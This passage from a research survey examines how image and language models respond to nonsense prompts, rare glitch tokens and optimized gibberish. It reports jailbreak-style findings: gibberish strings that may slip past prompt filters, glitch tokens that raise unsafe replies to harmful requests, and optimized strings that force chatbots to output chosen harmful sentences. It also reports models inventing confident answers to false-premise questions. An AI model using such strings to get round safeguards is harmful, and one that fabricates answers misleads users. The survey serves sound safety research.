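Other researchers objected within days. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reports that Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs and got sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was chance, or perhaps that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the Latin name of a species. The Conversation also pointed to Latin, noting that Apodidae is a family of birds, and warned that people had picked the published pictures from a larger set. Fragments of the "Contarra" string could also explain the mixed results. According to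 *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item on the dispute, they might appear with bugs half the time in the training data and with other animals the rest of the time, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the strings worked but thought it irrelevant that they came from DALL-E 2's pictures. He argued that the model draws different "secret words" each time and that any random string can consistently produce similar images. Janelle Shane's informal tests, described in AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, partly support him. She prompted DALL-E 2 with "wltlttf", which came from an old paint-naming network rather than DALL-E 2's pictures, and got a crisp, identifiable set of images. The word "cnlomeno", which DALL-E 2 had used to label a snail, produced food and grand architecture. But several words from a picture of marshmallow cereal did produce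 food, and Shane guessed that the writing is not random.

If every string produces pictures of some subject, a few will by luck match the picture they came from, and a person who tries enough strings will find them. Daras and Dimakis don't say how many they tried. A fair test would mix strings from the model's pictures with random ones and have judges match each set of results to a subject without knowing which strings were random.

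Daras and Dimakis concede much of this in their paper's section on limitations, where they write that robust strings are hard to find and that some generated text just leads to random images. But they argue that even a few working strings are a problem, because such strings might get past filters that block forbidden prompts, and because a system that behaves in "wildly unpredictable ways" is a concern even if it does so rarely. They also conjecture that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is close to "bird" on CLIP's map, which is similar to Bach's view.

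Marks found the response to gibberish mildly reassuring, while Daras and Dimakis found it worrying. They were making different forecasts. A forecast that the model would produce a well-formed picture of something would have been right nearly every time. Once someone had tried "Apoploe vesrreaitais", it was reasonable to forecast that the string would produce birds again, but nobody could have predicted birds beforehand, except perhaps a reader who noticed the Latin. Knowing the fragments might help predict the picture for a new string, though no one in this dispute tested such forecasts.

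### Default images in Midjourney

The early tests were small, and so were later informal ones. Weaviate's *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a company blog post named after the paper, describes one repeat on the newer DALL-E 3, in which "cagama gur gerano" produced a fantasy creature. A much larger study, *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025), looked for images that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, keeps producing in response to unrelated prompts.

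Researchers wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, corrupted words such as "tractoajrte", and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Each prompt produced four pictures. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten recurring images. One, named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Many strings lead to the same image, and a single string can lead to several of the ten, so the strings don't work like words in a vocabulary.

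The ten images resemble each other partly because Simonen and colleagues gave Midjourney the same seed each time, a number that fixes the starting noise, so they are weaker evidence of a stable default than they appear. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave different pictures that shared only some motifs. An observer could therefore expect portraits, birds, clouds and flowers from an unknown word, but would also need to know the seed to expect the lady with the bird.

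Known words easily overrode the default. An unknown word in a longer prompt had little effect, because Midjourney drew the known words. Adding "in the style of cubism" to an unknown word changed the style but kept the motif. Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar pictures for the same prompt, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones, so a forecast based on one version may not hold after an update.

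Simonen and colleagues then searched 757,728 pictures that users had made from short prompts between 2022 and 2025. A program grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded any group whose prompts shared words or meanings. It kept 4,715 groups, which contained about 5% of the pictures. These groups are candidates for default images. The 5% figure is a poor estimate for Midjourney as a whole because the sample left out longer prompts. The researchers found none of the ten images from the first experiment and attributed this to the users' random seeds.

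Simonen and colleagues left random characters, the closest match to a robot's "xxx", out of their main experiment because they wanted prompts that people would seriously use. They had tried some early on and report that these often trigger default images. They also note that some commercial systems now rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. A test of gibberish on those systems may measure the rewriting as much as the image model.

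People did not always notice the defaults. In a survey of 48 people, the researchers secretly replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in the prompt for one picture. Participants saw the original prompt and rated the picture 4.9 out of 7 on average, about the same as a picture with an unaltered prompt (4.6). A plain default image scored 2.4. People may not notice that the model has missed a word if the rest of the picture fits, and they are less likely to notice when the picture is polished.

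### New pictures from old patches

Lady-Birdhead is an unusual picture, and perhaps no training picture looked like it. Marks expected imitation to limit novelty, so it matters how a model trained only to resemble its data produces something new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explained this for small diffusion models that take no text in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

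They start from a puzzle. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could produce nothing new. Given a noisy picture x_t, the ideal correction pulls it towards every training picture x_i at once, with a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_i‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)).

The closer the noisy picture is to a training picture, the more weight that training picture gets, and the more strongly the ideal correction moves the noisy picture toward it. A small difference in weight therefore grows until one training picture dominates, and the model reproduces it exactly. The model can produce something original only if it has failed to learn the ideal correction.

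Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The network adjusts each pixel by looking only at a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. They calculated the best correction possible under these two limits. This correction moves each patch separately towards similar patches from anywhere in any training picture, so distant parts of the new picture can end up copying different originals. At the end, every pixel has the colour of the central pixel in whichever training patch its surroundings most resemble. They call the result a patch mosaic.

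Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and uses three-by-three-pixel windows. In a finished picture, each pixel only has to match the majority colour in the window centred on it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick meet this requirement, although neither training picture has a stripe, because at least six of the nine pixels in every window match the centre. Stripes one pixel thick fail because only three match. If a picture is 32 pixels high and its top and bottom edges count as neighbours, almost five million arrangements of horizontal stripes meet the requirement.

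Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predicting individual images is a much stricter test than forecasting which kinds will appear and how often, but it requires the training data and the starting noise. The test also did not involve unfamiliar prompts.

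Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula reproduced even these mistakes. In the last stages of generation, each window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. The whole garment can therefore be malformed even though every patch is a good copy of something in the data.

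Most current image models include attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. On a network with attention, the unmodified formula reached a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Attention should therefore reduce malformed pictures, but Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how it does so.

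One of Marks's commenters had raised the same problem about series of actions, and the three-legged trousers show that it can occur without any reward involved. Even an imitator limited to familiar parts can combine them into an unfamiliar whole. How well the parts fit together depends on how much of the whole the network processes at once.

### Consistent but disturbing pictures

Training pictures collected from the internet include violent and sexual ones, so a picture can be typical of the data and still be unwelcome. The best-known example is "Loab", a hollow-eyed woman with red cheeks whom the artist Steph Maj Swanson made public in September 2022. Swanson told AFP (Taipei Times, 2024) that she had been using negative prompts, which ask for something as far as possible from a description. Asking for the opposite of Marlon Brando produced a logo with the letters "DIGITA PNTICS", and asking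 for the opposite of that logo produced Loab. When Swanson altered the pictures with further prompts, the woman sometimes vanished for a few rounds and then came back, often beside children, some of them dismembered.

A negative prompt makes w negative in the guidance formula, which moves the picture away from the caption. Moving away from "Brando" doesn't specify a destination, so where the picture ends up depends on how the model has arranged everything else. That place could plausibly be both stable and impossible to guess. But Swanson never said which tool she used, so nobody can repeat the test, and some people suspected her of retouching the pictures, which she denied. She also chose what to make and what to post. Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023) argue in *‘Haunted’ AI* that much of the horror came from the audience. They find the figure in the first published picture androgynous, yet Swanson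 and the press presented it as a frightening woman. They also mention the "Crungus", a hairy monster that the image generator Craiyon drew for that invented word. The word is closer to a meaningless string than Swanson's prompts were, though it sounds like the name of a monster.

In pilot experiments for *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021), researchers entered prompts that combined ordinary words with the names of social platforms, such as "girl in the style of Tumblr" and "hate in the style of VSCO". Some of the resulting images resembled pornography or self-harm. The paper omits these images for propriety and doesn't report how often they appeared, so it shows only that such results can occur. The model had probably learned a real association in its training data, which a faithful imitator would be expected to reproduce.

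### Why pictures are an easy case

Across these tests, strange prompts led to pictures with familiar subjects and styles, sometimes in odd combinations, and hardly ever to static. This supports a broad forecast about the kind of picture a model will produce. The tests couldn't measure how well the models follow prompts, because these prompts contained nothing to follow. The forecast also doesn't cover harm, which depends on what a picture shows and who sees it.

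Diffusion models also have an advantage that most agents lack. They generate an image in many steps, each building on the last, so in principle errors could accumulate as they do in a driving model trained by imitation. But developers add varying amounts of noise to the training images and train the network to remove it, so it has practiced at nearly every stage between noise and a finished picture. Demonstrations used to train agents rarely have this coverage. For example, recordings of a cook rarely show a kitchen in every stage of disorder and how to recover from each.

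An image model's task ends when it finishes the picture, but an agent has to keep acting in a situation that its earlier actions have changed. If a kitchen robot responds to the meaningless prompt "xxx" by lighting the burner, it has to choose its next movement with the burner on. No experiment with DALL-E 2 or Midjourney included a choice like that.

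## Language models given nonsense questions and random text

Unlike an image model, which can only produce pictures, a language model can reply that a question makes no sense. In 2020 GPT-3 usually answered nonsense questions anyway, and this was the other half of Marks's evidence. Researchers have since studied why text predictors do this, and some companies now train models that say such questions make no sense most of the time.

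### GPT-3 and the eyes of a foot

Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) by adding new questions to the end of a prompt that contained five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that Lacker's foot has two eyes, that the sun and a blade of grass have one each, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

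The answers were wrong in a fairly regular way. "How many" questions got a small whole number. Questions about who was president of the United States in 1700 and 1620 got William Penn and James I, who held power over American colonies around those times. GPT-3 named the New York Yankees as winners of the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023. No team has won it more often, so the Yankees are the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the year, much like the optimal constant solution of a small classifier.

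An observer could therefore have predicted the kind of answer, but not always the exact answer. GPT-3's answer under Lacker's prompt was that a quoit contains three bonks, but its most likely number under a different prompt was two.

That other prompt came from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who thought Lacker's examples were to blame. Cammarata added an introduction saying that the AI in the conversation answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of that reply. GPT-3 then rejected the question about bonks. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including two strings of random letters and digits, and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it had no way of answering, such as a request for Larry Page's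 Gmail password.

Some of GPT-3's mistakes suggest what it learned from the examples in its prompt. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" when every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, but accepted it once the prompt included two sensible "How" questions. It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because a nonsense example had mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

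A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), used a similar prompt to argue that GPT-3 can often tell sense from nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that it was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) let GPT-3 choose between an answer, "I don't know" and "yo be real", then asked it strange questions with clear meanings. It replied "yo be real" when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance but not reliably, though his sample was small.

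His distinction matters for agents because a model that rejects anything unusual will handle gibberish well but may also refuse to deal with a real emergency of a kind absent from its training data.

### Why a good prediction can be a bad answer

GPT-3's training text contains many kinds of document, and the text so far is evidence about which kind the model is continuing. In an ideal predictor, the probability of a reply would be

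P(reply | text) = Σ_d P(d | text) · P(reply | d, text),

where d runs over the kinds of document that the text might come from. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the reply is true.

Suppose there are only two kinds. In one, which makes up 90% of cases, the person answering plays along with nonsense 95% of the time. In the other, that person objects 95% of the time. Five sensible questions with straight answers fit both kinds equally well, so they don't help to separate them. The chance of an objection to the first nonsense question is then

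0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

Adding one example of someone objecting to nonsense raises the chance of an objection to the next nonsense question to 66%, because such an example is nineteen times as likely in the second kind of document. A second example raises the chance to 93%. The examples change only which document the model is most likely to be continuing, while its weights and its knowledge of bonks stay the same.

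GPT-3's predictions were less certain than this idealised predictor's. After Cammarata's prompt and the question about bonks, the first word of "yo be real" had a probability of about 36%, and the first word of "A quoit has two bonks" had 17.5%. The tests always took the most probable word, so they recorded an objection. Ordinary random sampling would have produced "yo be real" only about a third of the time.

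"The sun has one eye" may be an accurate prediction of what comes next in a strange quiz, but it is useless to a person who wants to learn about the sun. Lacker's results show what GPT-3 did by default after five ordinary questions and answers, so they can't establish what it was unable to do.

### When the last word does not fit

Anthony Bau and Jacob Andreas tried to forecast a model's predictions after a surprising word. In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021), they give the example "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate…". A model could ignore the beginning of the sentence and predict whatever usually follows "ate". They call this the local prediction, p_L. It could instead ignore the odd word and predict from everything before it, which gives the global prediction, p_G. Or it could combine the two:

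p(next word) ∝ p_G^λ₁ · p_L^λ₂

The exponents set how much each prediction counts. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, it favours words that are reasonably probable under both predictions. For example, suppose p_G gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 and "lunch" 0.01, p_L gives them the reverse, and both give "the" 0.05. With both exponents at ½, "cold" and "lunch" each get a weight of about 0.032, while "the" gets 0.05, the highest of the three, although it isn't the most probable word under either prediction.

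Bau and Andreas trained small networks on English, Finnish and Mandarin text, and on artificial languages whose exact rules they knew. They cut sentences off at random points and added a common word to which the network gave a very low probability there. The local prediction fitted the English networks fairly well, and the global one fitted the Finnish and Mandarin networks better. A combination of the two fitted best, and in several cases it predicted a network's output almost as well as a second network trained on the same data did.

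That is encouraging for predictability, but the researchers chose the exponents that best fitted the test sentences, so part of the forecast was made after the fact. They had at most two exponents to choose, which limits how much this could have improved the result. Still, someone working with a new language would not know in advance whether to rely on the local or the global prediction. The transformers were also harder to predict than an older type of network, and they had only a few layers.

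### From repetition to invention

A model that has run out of facts has less to go on than one that meets a single odd word in an otherwise intact sentence. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created this situation by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt states that the following 25 colours are in the Olympic rings, then begins a numbered list. There are only five colours, so the model has no correct new answers left after the fifth item. They wrote 95 such questions and marked each item in a model's list as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item.

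Small models mostly repeated themselves, and large ones invented more. The Pythia models are a good test of this because their developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same way. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters also mainly repeated facts early in its training, and later gave more correct facts and more invented ones. Training models to follow instructions usually made them invent more.

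The order also appeared within single answers, where a model typically listed correct facts, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. In longer text, the shift from invention to exact repetition was gradual. In between, the model rephrased earlier statements or repeated a pattern with small changes, which Ivgi and colleagues call degenerate text.

In the test closest to a nonsense question, the Pythia models had to list 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", a made-up name, so no correct answer was possible. They never declined to answer. Models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of the items, and the larger ones more than 30%.

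None of the obvious remedies worked well. Choosing words more randomly reduced repetition but increased invention. When the researchers removed the number 25, so that a model could stop at any point, larger models still invented more. Nearly all the instruction-trained models invented more than before when told to list only facts they were sure of. Llama 3 70B, a partial exception, often stopped early or changed the subject, but it invented about as large a share of the facts it did give.

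Someone who knew a model's size and training could use this ordering to predict which failure to expect from it, at least among models of that generation. Unfortunately, the ordering also implies that better models fail in ways that are harder to notice. Anyone can see that a list contains "blue" nine times, but a reader has to look up twenty manga titles to discover that they are invented.

### How post-training changes the default

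Developers can train a different default into a model, as Kang and colleagues did when they taught Llama 2 to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar quiz questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic later found a similar default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, traced which internal features affected each answer, and checked these traces by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the real model. Questions put to the assistant activate features that lead to a "can't answer" reply by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress these "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", whom the researchers made up. When they artificially activated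 the features for familiar names, the model invented an answer for Batkin.

The default refusal can fail without any tampering, because a name the model recognises may switch it off even when the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written. Nonsense built from familiar terms might also switch off the refusal, though a question made entirely of invented words should not. This is a conjecture, since the study traced only questions about people, in one model.

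Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared text predictors with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, using 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. With the RLHF version of Llama 2, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 of the 100 answers on average, nearly twice as many as with the original. The RLHF models tended to use the same stock phrases in the same order and vary the text between them.

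When a trained model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original predictor. But the trained model was worse than the original at predicting text written by people, even after further training on that text.

Repeated runs are therefore easier to forecast after post-training. If an assistant objects to a question once, it will probably object when asked the same question again. But the prompts in this study were ordinary, such as a request to compare two programming languages, and we can't tell from similar answers to one prompt how the model will respond to a different one. Li and colleagues think the narrowing may be unavoidable in a system that acts, because it can't carry out a plan unless it can rely on its own next steps. If they are right, post-training moves an agent further from the broad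 range of human behaviour that Marks wanted it to imitate.

### Which models object

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026) measures how often current models object to nonsense. Its 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real terminology but make no sense. One concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of part of a board resolution. Three language models classify each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge that still engages with the premise, or acceptance of the nonsense.

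Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |
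| Mistral Large | 2% |

Results that Gostev added in May 2026 put the chat version of GPT-5.5 at 34% clear pushback, 39% partial challenge and 27% acceptance.

Newer models from the largest companies generally object more often than their predecessors. Anthropic's score rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91%. Arena writes that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much. This seems to understate OpenAI's progress, since its score rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48%. Google's rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37%. Most of the tested models from spring 2026 still go along with most of these questions.

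Size explains only part of the difference. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scores 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scores 78%. Arena concludes that objecting to nonsense is a skill that developers can train. This fits the evidence on learned defaults, although the scores can't show which part of a company's training caused the difference.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, published on a personal website, argues that the scores mix noticing nonsense with replying to it in a particular way. Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this reply the lowest mark, though they agreed only moderately well overall. A keyword search found explicit signs of detection in about 6% of the replies with that mark. But uncredited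 detection at that rate can't explain much of the gap between 2% and 91%. The lowest mark also seems fair for Gemini's reply, since it gives the user a scoring system for something that doesn't exist.

People ask questions based on a false assumption more often than they ask complete nonsense questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether five models were less confident when answering such questions. It used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half of the questions contained a false assumption. On a scale where 0.5 means that confidence didn't help separate the two kinds of question and 1 means that it separated them perfectly, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.58. A monitor that flags low-confidence answers would therefore do little better than chance at detecting the faulty questions.

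The same paper reports much better separation, of 0.97 to 0.99, on an older benchmark called SelfAware. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in subject and vocabulary, so a detector could do well by recognising the type of question. Most of the high score did not carry over to the Reddit questions. Davis had suspected that GPT-3 was also recognising the type of question.

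Defaults also differ among small models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on people's own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as ones about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented an answer 69% of the time. The reported gaps imply rates of about 26% for a Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model on the same questions. The on-device model refused fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so it had a strong habit of answering, which served it well only when the premise was true. An observer who had tested only the Ministral model would have greatly underestimated how often this one invents answers.

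### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the evidence that this helps them notice a broken question is mixed at best. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that they should query or decline to answer, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and larger models did little better than small ones.

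On BullshitBench, longer reasoning helped Anthropic's models slightly and hurt many others. With more reasoning, scores rose for 8 of the 25 models the critique compared, fell for 11 and barely changed for 6. Most changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average fell by about 0.09 for OpenAI's models and 0.10 for Google's, but by 0.27 for Moonshot's.

Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model uses extra thinking to build an answer rather than question the problem. The critique attributes the effect to the scoring instead. Judges mark a reply down if the answer overshadows the objection to the question, and reasoning made Claude's replies shorter but most other models' replies longer.

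One pair of replies fits both explanations. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its reply to a legal question by stating that there was "zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With extended reasoning, it called the question magnificent, built an answer from several theories, and got zero. The critique attributes the second reply to a deeper understanding. That may be so, but the second reply would leave a lawyer worse informed than the first.

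### Gibberish instructions around a sensible question

All these tests used faulty questions, but a meaningless instruction can also accompany a good question. Companies that build on language models usually supply a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompt with text unrelated to the task.

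The researchers searched for prompts that raised accuracy and, in separate runs, for prompts that led to wrong answers or to always choosing option A. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on personas, rituals or styles, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. The researchers tested the rest on sample questions, had the language model write variations on the best five, and repeated this over three rounds.

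They also ran a version with prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable clusters of letters, with a few English words left in to specify the answer format. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Best of seven ordinary prompts | Readable but irrelevant prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
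| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

Accuracy was lower with gibberish in the two smallest models, about the same in the third, and 14 points higher in the largest. The scores for ordinary prompts differ by multiples of 1.1 points, which implies a test of about 90 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a 14-point difference is harder to explain that way.

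These results don't necessarily mean that gibberish makes a model better at science. The largest model did suspiciously badly with the ordinary prompts. With one of them, it scored 54% on a set of school arithmetic problems, while OLMo, which has about a quarter as many parameters, scored 66%. Something other than difficulty probably lowered the larger model's scores, such as answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The gibberish prompts kept their English instructions about the format of the answer, which may explain much of their advantage. Batorski and colleagues conclude that such structural constraints can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

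Gibberish prompts were worse than readable ones at producing one specific behaviour, choosing option A. The best readable prompts, written around themes of coming first, made the largest model choose A 99.7% of the time without telling it to. Gibberish prompts reached 57%, still far above the 25% that an even spread over four options would give.

The readable prompts were also unreliable outside the conditions in which the search had found them. With one set, found for OLMo on multiple-choice medical questions, the model scored 49% on those questions. With the same prompts, OLMo scored 14% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 90% using prompts found for arithmetic. Prompts that suit lettered options may simply not suit a task that needs a number.

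A meaningless system prompt can therefore change a model's behavior, even when the user's question is clear. Batorski and colleagues kept only the strings that did best in their tests, so we can't tell from their results how often a random string would have this effect.

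## Rare tokens and strings found by search

In most of the tests so far, people typed whatever nonsense came to mind and observed the result. Other researchers have searched for inputs that make a model behave oddly, and their results are much less reassuring than getting a normal-looking picture.

### How a token can miss its training

Like DALL-E 2, most language models use a fixed vocabulary of tokens built by the byte-pair method. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, and the network looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network.

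Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training it, often from a smaller collection of text that may differ from the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how this leaves some tokens with little or no training, because a string can be common enough in the first collection to get its own token but hardly occur in the second. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, several tokens for Swiss German dialects came from a single file of solutions to a word game. The byte-pair method also leaves intermediate tokens in the vocabulary. It creates a token for "TheNitrome" while building one for the username "TheNitromeFan", and keeps the shorter token although it almost never occurs without the "Fan".

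In many models, a training step changes a token's embedding only if the token occurs in the text for that step. The exception is weight decay, which shrinks the numbers slightly every time. If a token never occurs, its embedding after n steps is

e_n = (1 − δ)ⁿ · e_0,

where e_0 is its random starting value and δ is the shrinkage per step. With δ = 0.00001 and 500,000 steps, less than 1% of the starting value remains, and the network has never learned what to do with it.

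A rare token can be less familiar to a network than a string of random characters. The tokenizer splits the random string into short pieces that appeared often in training, though in a different order. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is easier for a person to read, but some models receive it as a single token that hardly ever appeared in their training.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across that token in early 2023 while sorting tokens into groups with similar embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same few odd strings kept appearing. These strings lay close to the average of all the embeddings in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Several were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment.

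ChatGPT could not repeat certain tokens. It returned "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT cut the list to 374. Of these, 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

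GPT-3 responded much more strangely to the other 133 tokens. It answered some with evasions such as "I can't hear you" and others with an unrelated word, a misspelling or an insult. One token produced "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot". The researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable next token, so it should have given the same answer every time. They guessed that its top choices were so close in probability that tiny rounding errors decided between them. Seeing the reply to one of these tokens therefore might not be enough to predict the reply on the next run.

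The evasions, though not the insults, make some sense if the token was in effect a blank. People who experimented with the tokens found that ChatGPT filled the blank from the context. It repeated "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans" with "person" in place of "Mechdragon", and "2+5=ertodd" as "2+5=7". A person who saw no string in a request to repeat one would reply with something like "I can't hear you".

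The strangest replies came from the instruction-trained GPT-3, but this was not a controlled comparison, because Rumbelow and Watkins ran most of their tests on that model, expecting it to follow the request best. Instruction training may still have contributed. A plain text predictor can continue a request in many ways, so an irrelevant continuation is unremarkable. An instruction-trained model is trained to answer as one party to a conversation, and the ordinary requests in its training probably included no example of how that party responds to a word it can't read.

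Whether a string causes trouble depends on the text the model was trained on. Land and Bartolo could not confirm that "SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-2, but they did confirm it in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text.

### Searching whole vocabularies

Land and Bartolo turned the accidental discovery into a routine check. They ranked each model's tokens by how under-trained their embeddings looked and tested the top 2%. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% even after prompts designed to make the model repeat it. Every model they tested had confirmed tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Pythia 6.7B had 14 and Llama 3 8B had 556.

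For OLMo, a model with public training data, the ranking closely matched how often each token had occurred in training. Someone with the training data could therefore list the troublesome tokens in advance, which no one managed to do for DALL-E 2's gibberish. They could not predict from the list whether a token would produce a wrong word, endless repetition or an insult.

Searches also miss some glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector that found about 63% of them on average by relying on their tendency to cluster. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) instead searched for tokens that make a model's next-token predictions most uncertain, and detected glitch tokens more accurately than earlier methods across ten models.

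Recent models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one test. That figure overstates how many tokens cause unusual behavior, because models commonly miscount letters. The models failed to repeat about 7% to 10% of tokens, which is still far above Land and Bartolo's range, probably because a single wrong copy counts as a failure.

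Many of these failures are harder to notice than "You are a banana". When a user asked about "fort awesome", one model described a library of icons. Given "fortawesome" without the space, which is a glitch token, it described a game about building forts. A reader who didn't know the right answer would have no reason to doubt the second description.

The failures can also affect safety. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. Where the researchers had found a working replacement, they swapped the glitch token for ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and the rate fell to 6.1%. The wording was identical, so the difference came from how the text was split into tokens.

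### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

Optimised gibberish usually has many tokens, and its effect depends on their combination. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched by computer for unreadable strings that would make a chatbot produce each of 800 target sentences word for word. They tested two sizes each of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna. The table gives the share of sentences for which the search succeeded.

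| Target sentences | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Company emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

Short sentences were easier to produce than long ones. When the target was a random string, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time, so even under adversarial search the models strongly favoured coherent text. Marks took normal-looking responses to gibberish as a mildly good sign, but here whoever ran the search had chosen the normal-looking response.

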